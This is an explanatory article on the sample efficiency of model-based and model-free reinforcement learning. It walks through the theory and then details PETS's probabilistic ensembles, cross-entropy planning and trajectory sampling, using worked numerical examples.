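# Sample efficiency of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, from PETS to safe exploration

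## What sample efficiency measures, and why a learned model might improve it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a robot can learn to walk, or a program can learn to play a game. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer interactions to perform well. This matters because trials wear out a robot's motors, clinical trials need patients, and even simulators take time to run.

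Model-based methods have the agent learn a predictive model of its environment and try out actions inside the model, an old idea for reducing the number of samples it needs. Model-free methods learn what to do directly from experience, without such a model. Many researchers hold that model-based methods need far less experience. Their best-known evidence is PETS, a method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018. They reported that it matched strong model-free methods on a simulated running task with 8 to 125 times fewer samples. How far such a ratio applies to other tasks and methods depends on what the ratio counts and on what a model adds to the data it was trained on.

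### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′. For a simulated running robot, the state lists joint angles and velocities, the action lists motor torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each time step, with its state, action, reward and next state, is one sample.

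A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum. Theorists usually discount that sum, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. The quantity 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this case, goes by the name of effective horizon and measures roughly how far ahead the agent has to look. (Papers on simulated robots mostly report the plain, undiscounted sum over an episode, often one of 1,000 steps.)

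The value function V(s) gives the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with the Q-function of the best possible policy would have nothing left to learn, because in every state it could pick the action with the highest Q. That optimal function, Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

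Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action available in the next state. Given the transition probabilities, a computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Computing good actions from known dynamics is called planning. A learner doesn't know the dynamics, and model-based and model-free methods differ in how they deal with this.

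### Two families of method

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model-based approach as estimating the transition probabilities from data, then planning as if the estimate were true. In the simplest case, the estimate comes from a table of counts. If the agent took action a in state s ten times and landed in s′ on seven of them, the estimated probability of s′ is 0.7. With continuous states, a neural network usually replaces the table.

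What a model buys is the chance to go back. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics. In the real world an agent that has stepped off a ledge must carry on from the bottom. In a model it can return to the ledge and try the other direction, as often as the computer allows. (Their definition of model-based reinforcement learning also requires a policy or value function that covers all states, which by the letter excludes a pure planner like PETS. Most of the experimental literature counts both.)

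Q-learning is the standard model-free example, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. The agent keeps an estimate of Q and, after each sample, moves the entry for (s,a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′). This update uses the observed next state in place of the average over next states, so the agent never needs the transition probabilities. A learning rate between 0 and 1 sets how far the entry moves, and at 1 the new target replaces the old entry.

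Many of the experiments on this question use two more recent model-free methods as baselines. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) places both under policy grad
ient and actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of Q-values.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs its current policy for a batch of steps, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while discouraging large changes to the policy in any one round. After several passes over the batch, it discards the data and collects more, because its update assumes the data came from a policy close to the current one.

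Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a Q-function and a policy together, and trains the policy to seek high Q-values while staying somewhat random. It stores past samples in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it, so it keeps learning from data that much older policies collected.

PPO and SAC are both model-free, but PPO discards its samples after a few updates, while SAC stores them and reuses them many times. Comparing a model-based method only with PPO therefore tests the effect of reusing old data as well as the effect of learning a model.

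### What the number counts

Sample efficiency is the number of samples a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. The choice of level can change which method looks more efficient. Suppose a planner improves quickly but levels off at a return of 6,000, while a model-free learner starts slowly and keeps improving. The planner may reach a low target with fewer samples, but it will not reach a target above 6,000. The sample count also excludes computing time, which in this example is half a second per real step for the planner and a hundredth of a second for the model-free learner.

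| What the comparison holds fixed | Planner | Model-free learner | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return of 3,000 | 20,000 samples | 200,000 samples | Planner 10 times as efficient |
| A return of 5,000 | 50,000 samples | 400,000 samples | Planner 8 times as efficient |
| A return of 7,000 | never | 1,000,000 samples | Only the model-free learner arrives |
| A budget of 100,000 samples | return of 5,500 | return of 1,500 | Planner's return 3.7 times as high |
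| A return of 5,000, in computing time | 25,000 seconds | 4,000 seconds | Model-free learner 6 times as fast |

Every row describes the same two learning curves, but much of the result depends on the choice of threshold. A method's asymptotic performance is the level at which it settles when it gets as many samples as it can use. The planner can have a large advantage at a lower threshold and still fail at any threshold above its asymptotic performance, because it never reaches that level.

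Comparing returns at a fixed budget avoids choosing a threshold, but the resulting ratio, 3.7 in the table, doesn't measure sample efficiency. Adding a constant reward of 1 to each step of a 1,000-step episode doesn't change which policy is best, yet it raises the two returns to 6,500 and 2,500 and lowers their ratio to 2.6. The ratio of samples needed to reach a threshold stays the same, provided the threshold is also raised by 1,000.

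Moerland and colleagues count samples from the real environment, calls to the learned model, and computing operations separately. Model-based methods use more of the last two to reduce the first. This is often worthwhile for a robot, since at twenty actions a second it takes 42 minutes to collect 50,000 samples and five and a half hours to collect 400,000. It can also be impossible, because the invented planner needs half a second per decision and a robot that acts twenty times a second has only a twentieth of a second. In a fast simulator, where samples take almost no time to collect, the extra computation may not be worthwhile.

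Model-free methods can make a similar trade by training more often on the samples they already have. The update-to-data ratio is the number of learning updates per real sample. The original SAC has a ratio of 1, but each update draws 256 samples from the buffer, so it uses each stored sample about 256 times on average. PPO, with its published settings for simulated robots, uses each sample ten times. SAC can also run at a ratio of 5 or 20. Whether a higher ratio helps has to be tested, because a network that trains too much on little data can fit chance patterns in that data.

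### A corridor with a reward at the end

A toy problem shows how an agent can learn from fewer samples. The agent moves through a corridor of five cells, always stepping forward. The step out of the fifth cell earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn nothing. Nothing is random, the discount factor is 0.9, and all Q-values start at zero. How many samples does it take before the estimate for the first cell reflects the reward?

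One-step Q-learning with learning rate 1 and no replay updates each cell's entry as the agent leaves the cell, then discards the sample. On the first traversal, only the entry for cell 5 changes, because cells 1 to 4 each lead to a cell whose value is still zero. On the second, the agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5, which now has a positive value, so the entry for cell 4 rises. Each further traversal extends the positive values back by one cell.

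| Traversals | Samples so far | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

A model-based agent walks the corridor once. Its five samples record where each step leads and what reward it gives, which is a complete model of the corridor. The agent can then compute the whole bottom row by working backwards from the reward, so it needs five samples instead of 25.

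A Q-learner with a replay buffer can also manage with five samples, without making any predictions. If it replays its stored samples from last to first, the entry for cell 5 becomes 1, the entry for cell 4 then becomes 0.90, and so on down to cell 1. The five samples are also enough if the agent draws them at random. It then waits five draws on average for cell 5 to come up, five more for cell 4, and so on, for about 25 updates in all. Plain Q-learning made the same number of updates but needed five times as much experience.

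The plain Q-learner needed extra trips because it threw samples away after one use. Learning a model is one way to reuse them, and replay is another. Moerland and colleagues treat a replay buffer as a kind of model, a table of transitions that holds the raw data instead of a summary, and they call the line between the two thin. Replay is still usually classed as model-free, since the agent trains only on transitions that really happened. The corridor example gives reason for suspicion whenever a model-based method with heavy reuse beats a model-free method with little. The proper comparison is with a model-free method that reuses its data as much, which researchers later tested on Atari games and broad benchmark suites.

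A learned model can generalise beyond the data in a replay buffer, which holds only the actions that the agent took, in the states where it took them. A neural network trained on a robot leg's response to torques of 0.3 and 0.5 will also predict the response to 0.4, and a planner can use that prediction. The dynamics also stay the same while the agent learns, so a prediction of how a joint moves under a given torque remains valid when the policy changes, whereas an estimate of what the current policy will earn goes out of date. A model can also be reused when the goal changes. Moerland and colleagues describe an experiment in which Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward in a pendulum swing-up task after 100 trials and found that the model-based learner adapted much faster, with less new data. Generalisation is risky, however, because the model's predictions have to be right where the agent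 has little or no data, whereas replay uses only recorded experience.

### What theory establishes for finite problems

The corridor has no randomness. In a random environment, the agent has to repeat each action to estimate the probabilities of its outcomes. For problems with finitely many states and actions, statisticians have a fairly complete answer to how many repetitions model-based and model-free methods need.

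The cleanest version of the question assumes a generative model. This is a simulator that, for any state and action the learner names, returns a random next state with the true probabilities. (In spite of its name it isn't a learned model. It stands for the real environment, minus the difficulty of getting to the state one wants to test.) Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε (epsilon) the tolerable error, so that the value of the learned policy must lie within ε of the best possible in every state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which means that values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Chen and colleagues analyse the plain model-based recipe: draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair, tabulate the frequencies, plan. It succeeds with high probability once the total number of samples reaches the order of

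SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method of any kind can guarantee better across all problems of that size. Statisticians call such a rate minimax optimal, meaning that it is the best achievable in the worst case.

A two-state example from the lower-bound proof explains the cube. In one state the agent earns 1 per step and stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves to the other state, where it earns nothing forever. The value of the rewarding state is 1/(1−γp). At γ = 0.99, this value is 75 if p = 0.99663 and about 77 if p = 0.99700. A learner that must know the value to within 1 has to tell these two cases apart, and can do so only by observing how often the agent stays. The two probabilities differ by α, which is under 0.0004, and distinguishing them takes on the order of p(1−p)/α² observed transitions from the rewarding state, about 25,000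 here.

In general, the proof sets 1−p proportional to 1−γ, so changing the probability by α shifts the value by roughly α/(1−γ)². A shift of ε therefore requires an α of about (1−γ)²ε. Substituting this α into the coin-toss formula gives (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which simplifies to 1/((1−γ)³ε²). The factor SA appears because every state-action pair could contain a coin like this.

A planner can do well with a model whose individual predictions are poor. This matters because a table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, far more than the SA entries of a Q-function, which might suggest that the model is harder to learn. Chen and colleagues argue that the model doesn't have to be accurate. With the horizon and error tolerance fixed, the number of samples needed to evaluate a given policy grows in proportion to S, although that policy's transition table has S² entries. With a thousand states,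 that means some multiple of a thousand samples for a table of a million unknown probabilities. Most of the estimated probabilities stay rough, but their errors largely cancel when the model is used to compute the policy's value.

Plain Q-learning does worse. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that with two or more actions it needs on the order of

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

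samples in the same setting. The best earlier analyses had only guaranteed a fifth power, which left open whether the weakness lay in the algorithm or in the mathematics. Li and colleagues improved the guarantee to the fourth power, and they also built a problem with just four states and two actions on which Q-learning really does show that dependence. Relative to the model-based recipe the loss is one factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 that is a factor of about 100, with constants and logarithms left out. At γ = 0.9 it would be 10.

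The loss comes from the "max" in the update. If several actions are equally good and the estimates of their values are noisy, the largest estimate is probably too high, and Q-learning copies this error into the value of the preceding state. With only one action per state, there is no maximum to take, and the algorithm reduces to temporal difference learning. Li and colleagues show that the sample requirement then drops back to the optimal third power.

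Part of the theoretical gap between model-based and model-free learners comes from whether they keep their data, so these results don't prove that having a model is worth a factor of 100. The Q-learner in the theorem, like the one in the corridor, uses each sample once and discards it. If it stored its samples and kept updating on them with a shrinking learning rate until nothing changed, it would settle on the optimal Q-values for the observed frequencies, which are exactly what the planner computes. But Chen and colleagues call a method model-free only if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would, however many samples come in, so a learner with an ever-growing buffer doesn't qualify.

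A better algorithm can close the gap within the same memory limit. Li and colleagues report that Wainwright's variance-reduced Q-learning reaches the third power for ε between 0 and 1, which is high accuracy given that values run up to 100 at γ = 0.99. The algorithm periodically uses a large batch of samples to compute one precise update for its current estimate. It then uses fresh samples only to measure how the update changes as the estimate moves away from that reference point. These changes are small, so their noise is small too. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still an open question whether any model-free method can be optimal at every accuracy and sample size while keeping its memory advantage.

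### The price of using a model

In experiments up to 2020, the amount of data saved by using a learned model varied widely. Moerland and colleagues cite a 20- to 40-fold saving on a small grid world for Dyna, Sutton's 1990 method that mixes real and simulated updates, and roughly a 2- to 5-fold saving for later methods that applied the same principle with neural networks. They also cite PILCO, which learned to control a real cart with a pole on it from under 20 seconds of experience. However, they also describe the common view that a learned model saves data early but lowers asymptotic performance.

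One drawback of a learned model is model bias, a systematic error in its predictions that arises when there is too little data or the chosen family of functions doesn't fit. This error affects the agent's decisions. Errors also build up in a rollout, where the agent looks ahead, say, thirty steps by feeding the model its own predictions. If the dynamics amplify a small deviation by 10 per cent per step, an error in the first step is about sixteen times as large by the thirtieth, and every later step adds its own error.

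Model exploitation is a more serious problem, because the search for good actions makes it worse. A planner picks the plan the model rates highest, which may be a good plan or one the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true value is zero, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will have a predicted value of about 3.2 on average. With a million plans, that average rises to nearly 5. A policy trained on simulated data exploits the model in the same way, but more slowly, by drifting towards states where the simulation overestimates the reward.

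Model-free methods can have this problem too, as the proof about Q-learning's overestimates showed. But a planner can choose a sequence of thirty actions that nobody has tried, and end up far from any data. Ordinary training partly corrects the problem, because when the agent carries out a plan whose return was overestimated and the plan fails, the failure supplies samples exactly where the model was wrong. Each correction requires one bad trial. A planner could avoid some of those trials if its model estimated how much data supports each prediction, because the plans that exploit errors tend to lead where there is very little.

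## How PETS learns its model and chooses actions

A Gaussian process is a model that already provides such an estimate. It predicts the outcome of a new state and action from similar recorded ones, and the variance of its prediction grows as the similarity weakens. It can learn from a few hundred samples, but the computation it needs rises steeply with more data and more state variables. Neural networks can handle large datasets and complicated dynamics, but on a small dataset they tend to overfit, which means that they fit chance patterns and then predict badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, with the aim of having a model that works on both small and large datasets. PETS trains several neural networks, each of which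 predicts a range of outcomes, and plans by simulating many possible futures with them.

### PILCO and the single-network planner

*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, which learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart. PILCO's model is a Gaussian process, which stores every recorded state and action with the change in state that followed. For a new state and action, it predicts a weighted combination of the stored changes, giving the most weight to those from similar states and actions. The variance of the prediction starts at a fixed value and falls as nearby data accumulate.

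Suppose the starting variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the model has been fitted to a single sample. The length-scale is the distance over which the model assumes that outcomes stay similar. The variance of the prediction is about 0.01 at the sample, 0.64 one length-scale away, and almost exactly 1 three length-scales away, as if the model had no data.

PILCO takes this variance into account when it predicts future states. Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated version of the cart task. The average success rate was 94.52 per cent with the full model and 0 per cent when they treated the same model's predictions as certain. The random pushes at the start rarely bring the pole near upright, so the model has to extrapolate to the states that matter most for the task. If PILCO treats those extrapolations as certain, it optimises its controller against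 trajectories that are close to arbitrary.

PILCO's computing time for each predicted time step grows with the square of the number of samples, so a hundred times more data takes 10,000 times as long. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a faster approximation after 300 samples. The usual Gaussian processes also assume that similar states and actions have similar outcomes, which fails when a robot's foot is about to touch the ground, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the foot keeps moving or stops.

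*Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network instead. One of its tasks was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. PETS's ratios of 8 and 125 come from the same task. The paper's settings for the half-cheetah were ten random runs of 1,000 steps, followed by seven rounds of nine more runs of the same length. That makes 73,000 samples, far more than the number at which PILCO needed its approximation.

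Their agent had a single network with two hidden layers of 500 units, which predicted one outcome for each state and action. To choose an action, it generated random action sequences, used the network to predict the result of each, and took the first action of the best sequence. It then observed the new state and searched again. Between rounds, it retrained the network on all the data collected so far.

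A simulated swimmer learned to move forward well with 20 times fewer samples than it needed under TRPO, a model-free method and forerunner of PPO, but its final reward stayed below TRPO's. On the half-cheetah, planning further ahead made the results worse because some of the network's predictions, such as the robot's forward position, became less accurate over many steps. The agent had no measure of how reliable its predictions were.

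Chua and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to overfitting early in learning, when the network has seen little data. PETS therefore replaces the single network with a model that represents its uncertainty, as PILCO's does. It also uses a better search for actions, but otherwise keeps Nagabandi and colleagues' general scheme.

### A network that predicts a mean and a variance

Each network in PETS outputs two numbers for every state variable, a mean μ and a variance σ². Together they define a Gaussian distribution over the outcome. PETS trains the network by minimising a loss, a number that is lower when the predictions fit the data better. For a single state variable with observed outcome y, the loss is

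Σ [ (μ − y)² / σ² + log σ² ]

with the sum running over all samples. (With several state variables, PETS adds the same expression for each one.) Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigned to what actually happened.

The first part is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so the same error adds more to the loss when the network predicted a narrow range than when it predicted a wide one. With this part alone, the network could reduce the loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The second part, log σ², prevents that because it rises with the variance.

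Suppose the network's mean is off by 0.2, so that the squared error is 0.04.

| Predicted variance | Squared error ÷ variance | Log of variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | −4.61 | −0.61 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | −3.22 | −2.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | −1.39 | −1.23 |

The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Over many samples, the network therefore learns to output a variance close to the typical squared error for each kind of state and action. For a walking robot, the variance could be small while a foot is in the air and large when it lands. If the variance were fixed at 1, minimising the loss would mean minimising the squared error, as Nagabandi and colleagues did.

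The outcome y is the change in the state, as it was for PILCO and for Nagabandi and colleagues. PETS adds the predicted change to the current state to get the next state. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, a joint at 1.200 radians that turns at 0.5 radians per second will be at 1.205 radians one step later. A network that predicted the next state by copying the current one would be off by only 0.005 radians, although it would have learned nothing about how the robot moves. Training the network to predict the change makes it learn the part that depends on the dynamics. PETS also represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so that nearby angles such as 359 degrees and 1 degree have similar inputs.

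### Keeping the variance within bounds

The loss trains the variance only at states and actions in the data. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its starting variance, but a neural network can output anything. Chua and colleagues found that the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. A planner often evaluates actions outside the data, so it regularly encounters these values. A variance near zero would make it plan as if an unreliable prediction were certain, and an enormous one could make its simulated robot jump to impossible states.

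Their remedy is to keep the variance between the lowest and highest values that the network outputs on its training data. The network outputs the logarithm of the variance, and PETS adjusts this number in two steps:

1. log σ² becomes max − softplus(max − log σ²)
2. log σ² becomes min + softplus(log σ² − min)

Here max and min are the upper and lower bounds, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). This function is close to zero when x is well below zero and close to x when x is well above it, so it works like a cut-off with a smooth corner. The training method needs this smoothness to compute slopes. Training also adjusts the bounds, with a small penalty that stops them from spreading beyond the range of the training data.

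With invented bounds of −8 and −2, the adjustment has the following effect:

| Raw log variance | Variance without bounds | Adjusted log variance | Variance with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | −5.0 | 0.0068 |
| −30 | about 10⁻¹³ | −8.0 | 0.00034 |

Values inside the range hardly change, and extreme values end up at the nearest bound. The bounds prevent extremely large or small variances, but they don't make the variance correct in unfamiliar states. PETS uses several networks because a single network's output doesn't reliably show where data is lacking.

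### Five networks instead of one

PETS trains five networks with the same structure, each on its own bootstrap sample of the data. If the agent has collected N data points, PETS draws N times at random and puts each data point back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given data point appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63 per cent for large N. With 10,000 data points, each network therefore trains on about 6,300 different ones.

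The networks also start from different random weights. Training pulls all five towards similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but where there is little, their predictions depend on each network's starting weights and the samples it happened to get, so they tend to disagree. PETS uses this disagreement as a sign that data is missing. It is a substitute for Bayesian inference, which would weigh every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data and is much harder to carry out for neural networks.

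The combination of an ensemble with predicted variances comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. In one test, they fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. A single network that learned to predict a variance estimated the uncertainty better than an ensemble trained only on squared error. An ensemble of networks that predicted variances did better still, especially far from the 20 points.

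However, they found that bootstrapping made their results worse. They recommend training every network on all the data, because different starting weights and a different order of samples already produce enough variety. So the bootstrap may not be essential to PETS. A more basic weakness is that five networks with the same structure, trained on mostly the same data, can agree on a wrong prediction. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that there is enough data, though their disagreement is still good evidence that data is missing.

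### Separating noise from lack of data

The ensemble's predictions contain two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as a motor that responds slightly differently each time. PETS represents it with the variance that each network predicts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so unlike aleatoric uncertainty, it shrinks with more data. PETS represents it with the disagreement between networks.

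Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the means + mean of the variances

Suppose there are only two networks. For the same state and action, one predicts a mean of 1.0 and the other a mean of 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

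- The aleatoric variance is the average of the two predicted variances. Both are 0.1² = 0.01, so the average is 0.01.
- The epistemic variance is the variance of the two means. They lie 0.2 on either side of their average of 1.2, so it is 0.2² = 0.04.
- The total variance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

More data could remove four-fifths of this uncertainty. If the agent tried the action often enough for the two means to move to 1.19 and 1.21, the epistemic variance would fall to 0.0001. The aleatoric variance would still be 0.01, because the environment would be as noisy as before.

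### Searching for a good plan

PETS chooses actions by model predictive control. At every time step, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next several steps. It carries out only the first action, observes the real next state, and searches again from there. Replanning from the real state limits the effect of prediction errors.

A plan's horizon is the number of steps in it. If the horizon is short, the agent may choose actions that bring reward now but leave it in a state from which it can't recover. Prediction errors build up over a long horizon, as Nagabandi and colleagues saw on the half-cheetah. Chua and colleagues argue that PETS handles long horizons better because its simulated futures spread out over time, so distant rewards depend less on which plan the agent picks and have little effect on its choice.

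The half-cheetah has six motors, so a 30-step plan consists of 180 torques. Nagabandi and colleagues' random search has almost no chance of finding a good plan that long. Even if a good plan needed just 20 of those torques to be in the correct half of their range, only about one random plan in a million would qualify.

PETS uses the cross-entropy method, which concentrates its search on the kinds of plan that have scored well. Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021), in *MBRL-Lib*, a paper on a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, describe it as follows:

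1. Start with a mean and a variance for every number in the plan.
2. Draw a set of candidate plans at random from these Gaussian distributions.
3. Use the model to predict the reward of each candidate.
4. Select the candidates with the highest rewards, known as the elites.
5. Replace the means and variances with those of the elites, then return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the best candidate or the final mean. Pineda and colleagues note that averaging the top candidates is often better than taking the best one, because it reduces overfitting to the model's quirks.

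Chua and colleagues compared the two search methods on the half-cheetah, using the simulator in place of a learned model. Both methods used 2,500 candidate plans, and the cross-entropy method, which split them into five rounds of 500, did much better.

Step 3 requires a way to score predicted states. According to Pineda and colleagues, the programmer supplies the reward function in the original PETS code, along with hand-written transformations of the network's inputs. Nagabandi and colleagues also assumed that the reward function was known. This is reasonable for a running robot, because the designer knows that the reward is mostly forward speed. But PPO and SAC use only the rewards they collect, so PETS has some extra information in a comparison with them.

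### Simulating each plan with 20 particles

To score a plan, PETS creates 20 particles, which are simulated copies of the agent that all start in its current state. At each step of the plan, PETS assigns each particle to one of the five networks. That network predicts a mean and a variance for the change in the particle's state, and PETS samples a change from this distribution and applies it to the particle. The plan's score is the average total reward across the 20 particles.

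This requires a lot of computation. With 2,500 candidates, 20 particles and a horizon of 30 steps, a single decision takes 1.5 million predictions. By Chua and colleagues' standard, a robot has 50 milliseconds to make them.

PETS can assign particles to networks in two ways. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network for the whole plan.

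The choice affects how far the particles spread. If the two networks predict changes of 1.0 and 1.4 and the agent repeats the same action for 25 steps, half the particles under TS∞ end up around 25 and the other half around 35, so the disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of 5. Under TS1, each particle mixes the two networks, so most of their differences cancel and the particles gather around 30, with a standard deviation of 1.

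TS∞ is closer to the real situation, because the agent doesn't know which network is right but the laws of motion don't change from one step to the next. TS1 treats missing knowledge as fresh noise at each step, and PILCO does something similar. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the model's uncertainty. However, TS1 keeps the particles from splitting into widely separated groups.

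TS∞ also lets PETS separate the two kinds of uncertainty several steps ahead. The variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the averages of the five groups is epistemic. With 20 particles the separation is only approximate, because each network has just four and some random noise remains in each group's average. If the aleatoric variance is 0.01, this noise adds about 0.002 to the estimated epistemic variance after one step. That is a small error if the true epistemic variance is 0.04, but it is 20 times a true value of 0.0001.

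Using several networks also makes it harder for a planner to exploit errors in the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 worthless plans, averaging five networks with independent errors would cut the overestimate from about 3.2 to about 1.4. The real improvement is probably smaller, because networks trained on mostly the same data will share some errors.

### One decision with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how these parts work together. A cart is at position 0, and its target is position 2. An action is a push, and the reward at each step is minus the cart's distance from the target. Network A predicts that a push of 1 moves the cart by 1.0, and network B predicts 1.4. Both networks scale the predicted movement in proportion to the push and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent uses TS∞ and plans two steps ahead with four particles, two for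 each network.

One candidate plan is a push of 1.5 followed by no push. Network A predicts that the cart will move to 1.5, and network B predicts 2.1. With some random noise at each step, the particles might move like this:

| Particle | Network | Position after step 1 | Position after step 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 2 | A | 1.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| 3 | B | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
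| 4 | B | 2.2 | 2.1 | −0.3 |

The average is −0.58, which is the score of this plan. The agent scores four other random plans in the same way, here with the same noise:

| First push | Second push | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −3.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.48 |

If the cross-entropy method keeps the best two plans, the elites are (1.0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.0). The new mean is a first push of 1.25 and a second push of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each. The method then samples the next candidates from this narrower range. After several more rounds, the search should settle on a first push of about 1.4 and almost no second push.

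A planner that used only the networks' average prediction, a movement of 1.2 per unit of push, would push with a force of 1.67 to land exactly on the target. PETS pushes less because it calculates the distance from the target under each network and then averages the two distances. A push of about 1.4 lands on the target if network B is right and falls 0.6 short if network A is right, for an average distance of 0.3. A push of 1.67 misses by 0.33 in both cases.

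The agent pushes with a force of 1.4, and the real cart moves to 1.7, while the networks had predicted 1.4 and 1.96. The agent stores the result as a new sample, discards the planned second push and plans again from position 1.7. It keeps using the same two networks until the end of the trial, when it retrains them. After training on more samples like this one, both networks would predict a movement of about 1.2 per unit of push, and they would mostly agree.

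The algorithm starts with one trial of random actions. It then trains the five networks, which are its only learned components, on all the data collected so far. Next, it runs a trial in which it plans every action as above, adds the new samples to the data and returns to the training step.

### What PETS leaves out

PETS has no policy, so it searches for each action. Like SAC, it keeps its past samples, but it uses them only to train its networks. It has to repeat the whole search at every step, even in a state it has seen many times, whereas a trained policy would need only one pass through a network. Chua and colleagues tried to train a policy by tracing how small changes in its actions would affect the predicted reward, but this didn't work well. They suspected that these effects become chaotic over many steps. Later methods, such as MBPO, instead train a policy on short simulated rollouts.

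PETS maximises the average predicted reward, with no separate penalty for uncertainty, so it can choose a plan with a small chance of disaster. Suppose all 20 particles predict a reward of 5 for one plan. For another, 16 particles predict 10, but the four that use one of the five networks predict −10. The averages are 5 and 6, so PETS chooses the second plan, even though that network predicts a serious failure.

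Uncertainty can still influence the choice through the shape of the reward. Deisenroth and colleagues gave PILCO a cost that rises with distance from the target but levels off at 1. In their simulated cart task, a state that is certainly one metre from the target has a cost of almost 1. If the cart is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75 metres away, the expected cost is only about 0.70, because the cost is much lower at 0.25 metres but barely higher at 1.75. PILCO therefore favours uncertain outcomes when the cart is far from the target. Close to the target it favours more certain ones, because uncertainty there can only raise the expected cost. A planner that averages rewards can thus seek or avoid uncertainty, depending on how the designer wrote the reward.

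Later researchers added explicit terms for uncertainty to the score the planner gives each plan. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, and the method is the original PETS when the penalty weight is zero. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) penalizes aleatoric uncertainty, rewards epistemic uncertainty, and includes a term for predicted safety violations.

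Such a bonus encourages exploration. PETS never tries an action just to learn from it, and Chua and colleagues left this kind of exploration to future work. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes both PETS and PILCO as greedy, meaning that they always choose what looks best on average under their current model. A greedy agent can keep repeating a familiar choice and miss a better one. Suppose all five networks predict that a familiar route is worth 5, but for an unfamiliar route they predict −5, 0, 3, 7 and 10. The unfamiliar route averages 3, so PETS takes the familiar one and never finds out whether the other is worth 10.

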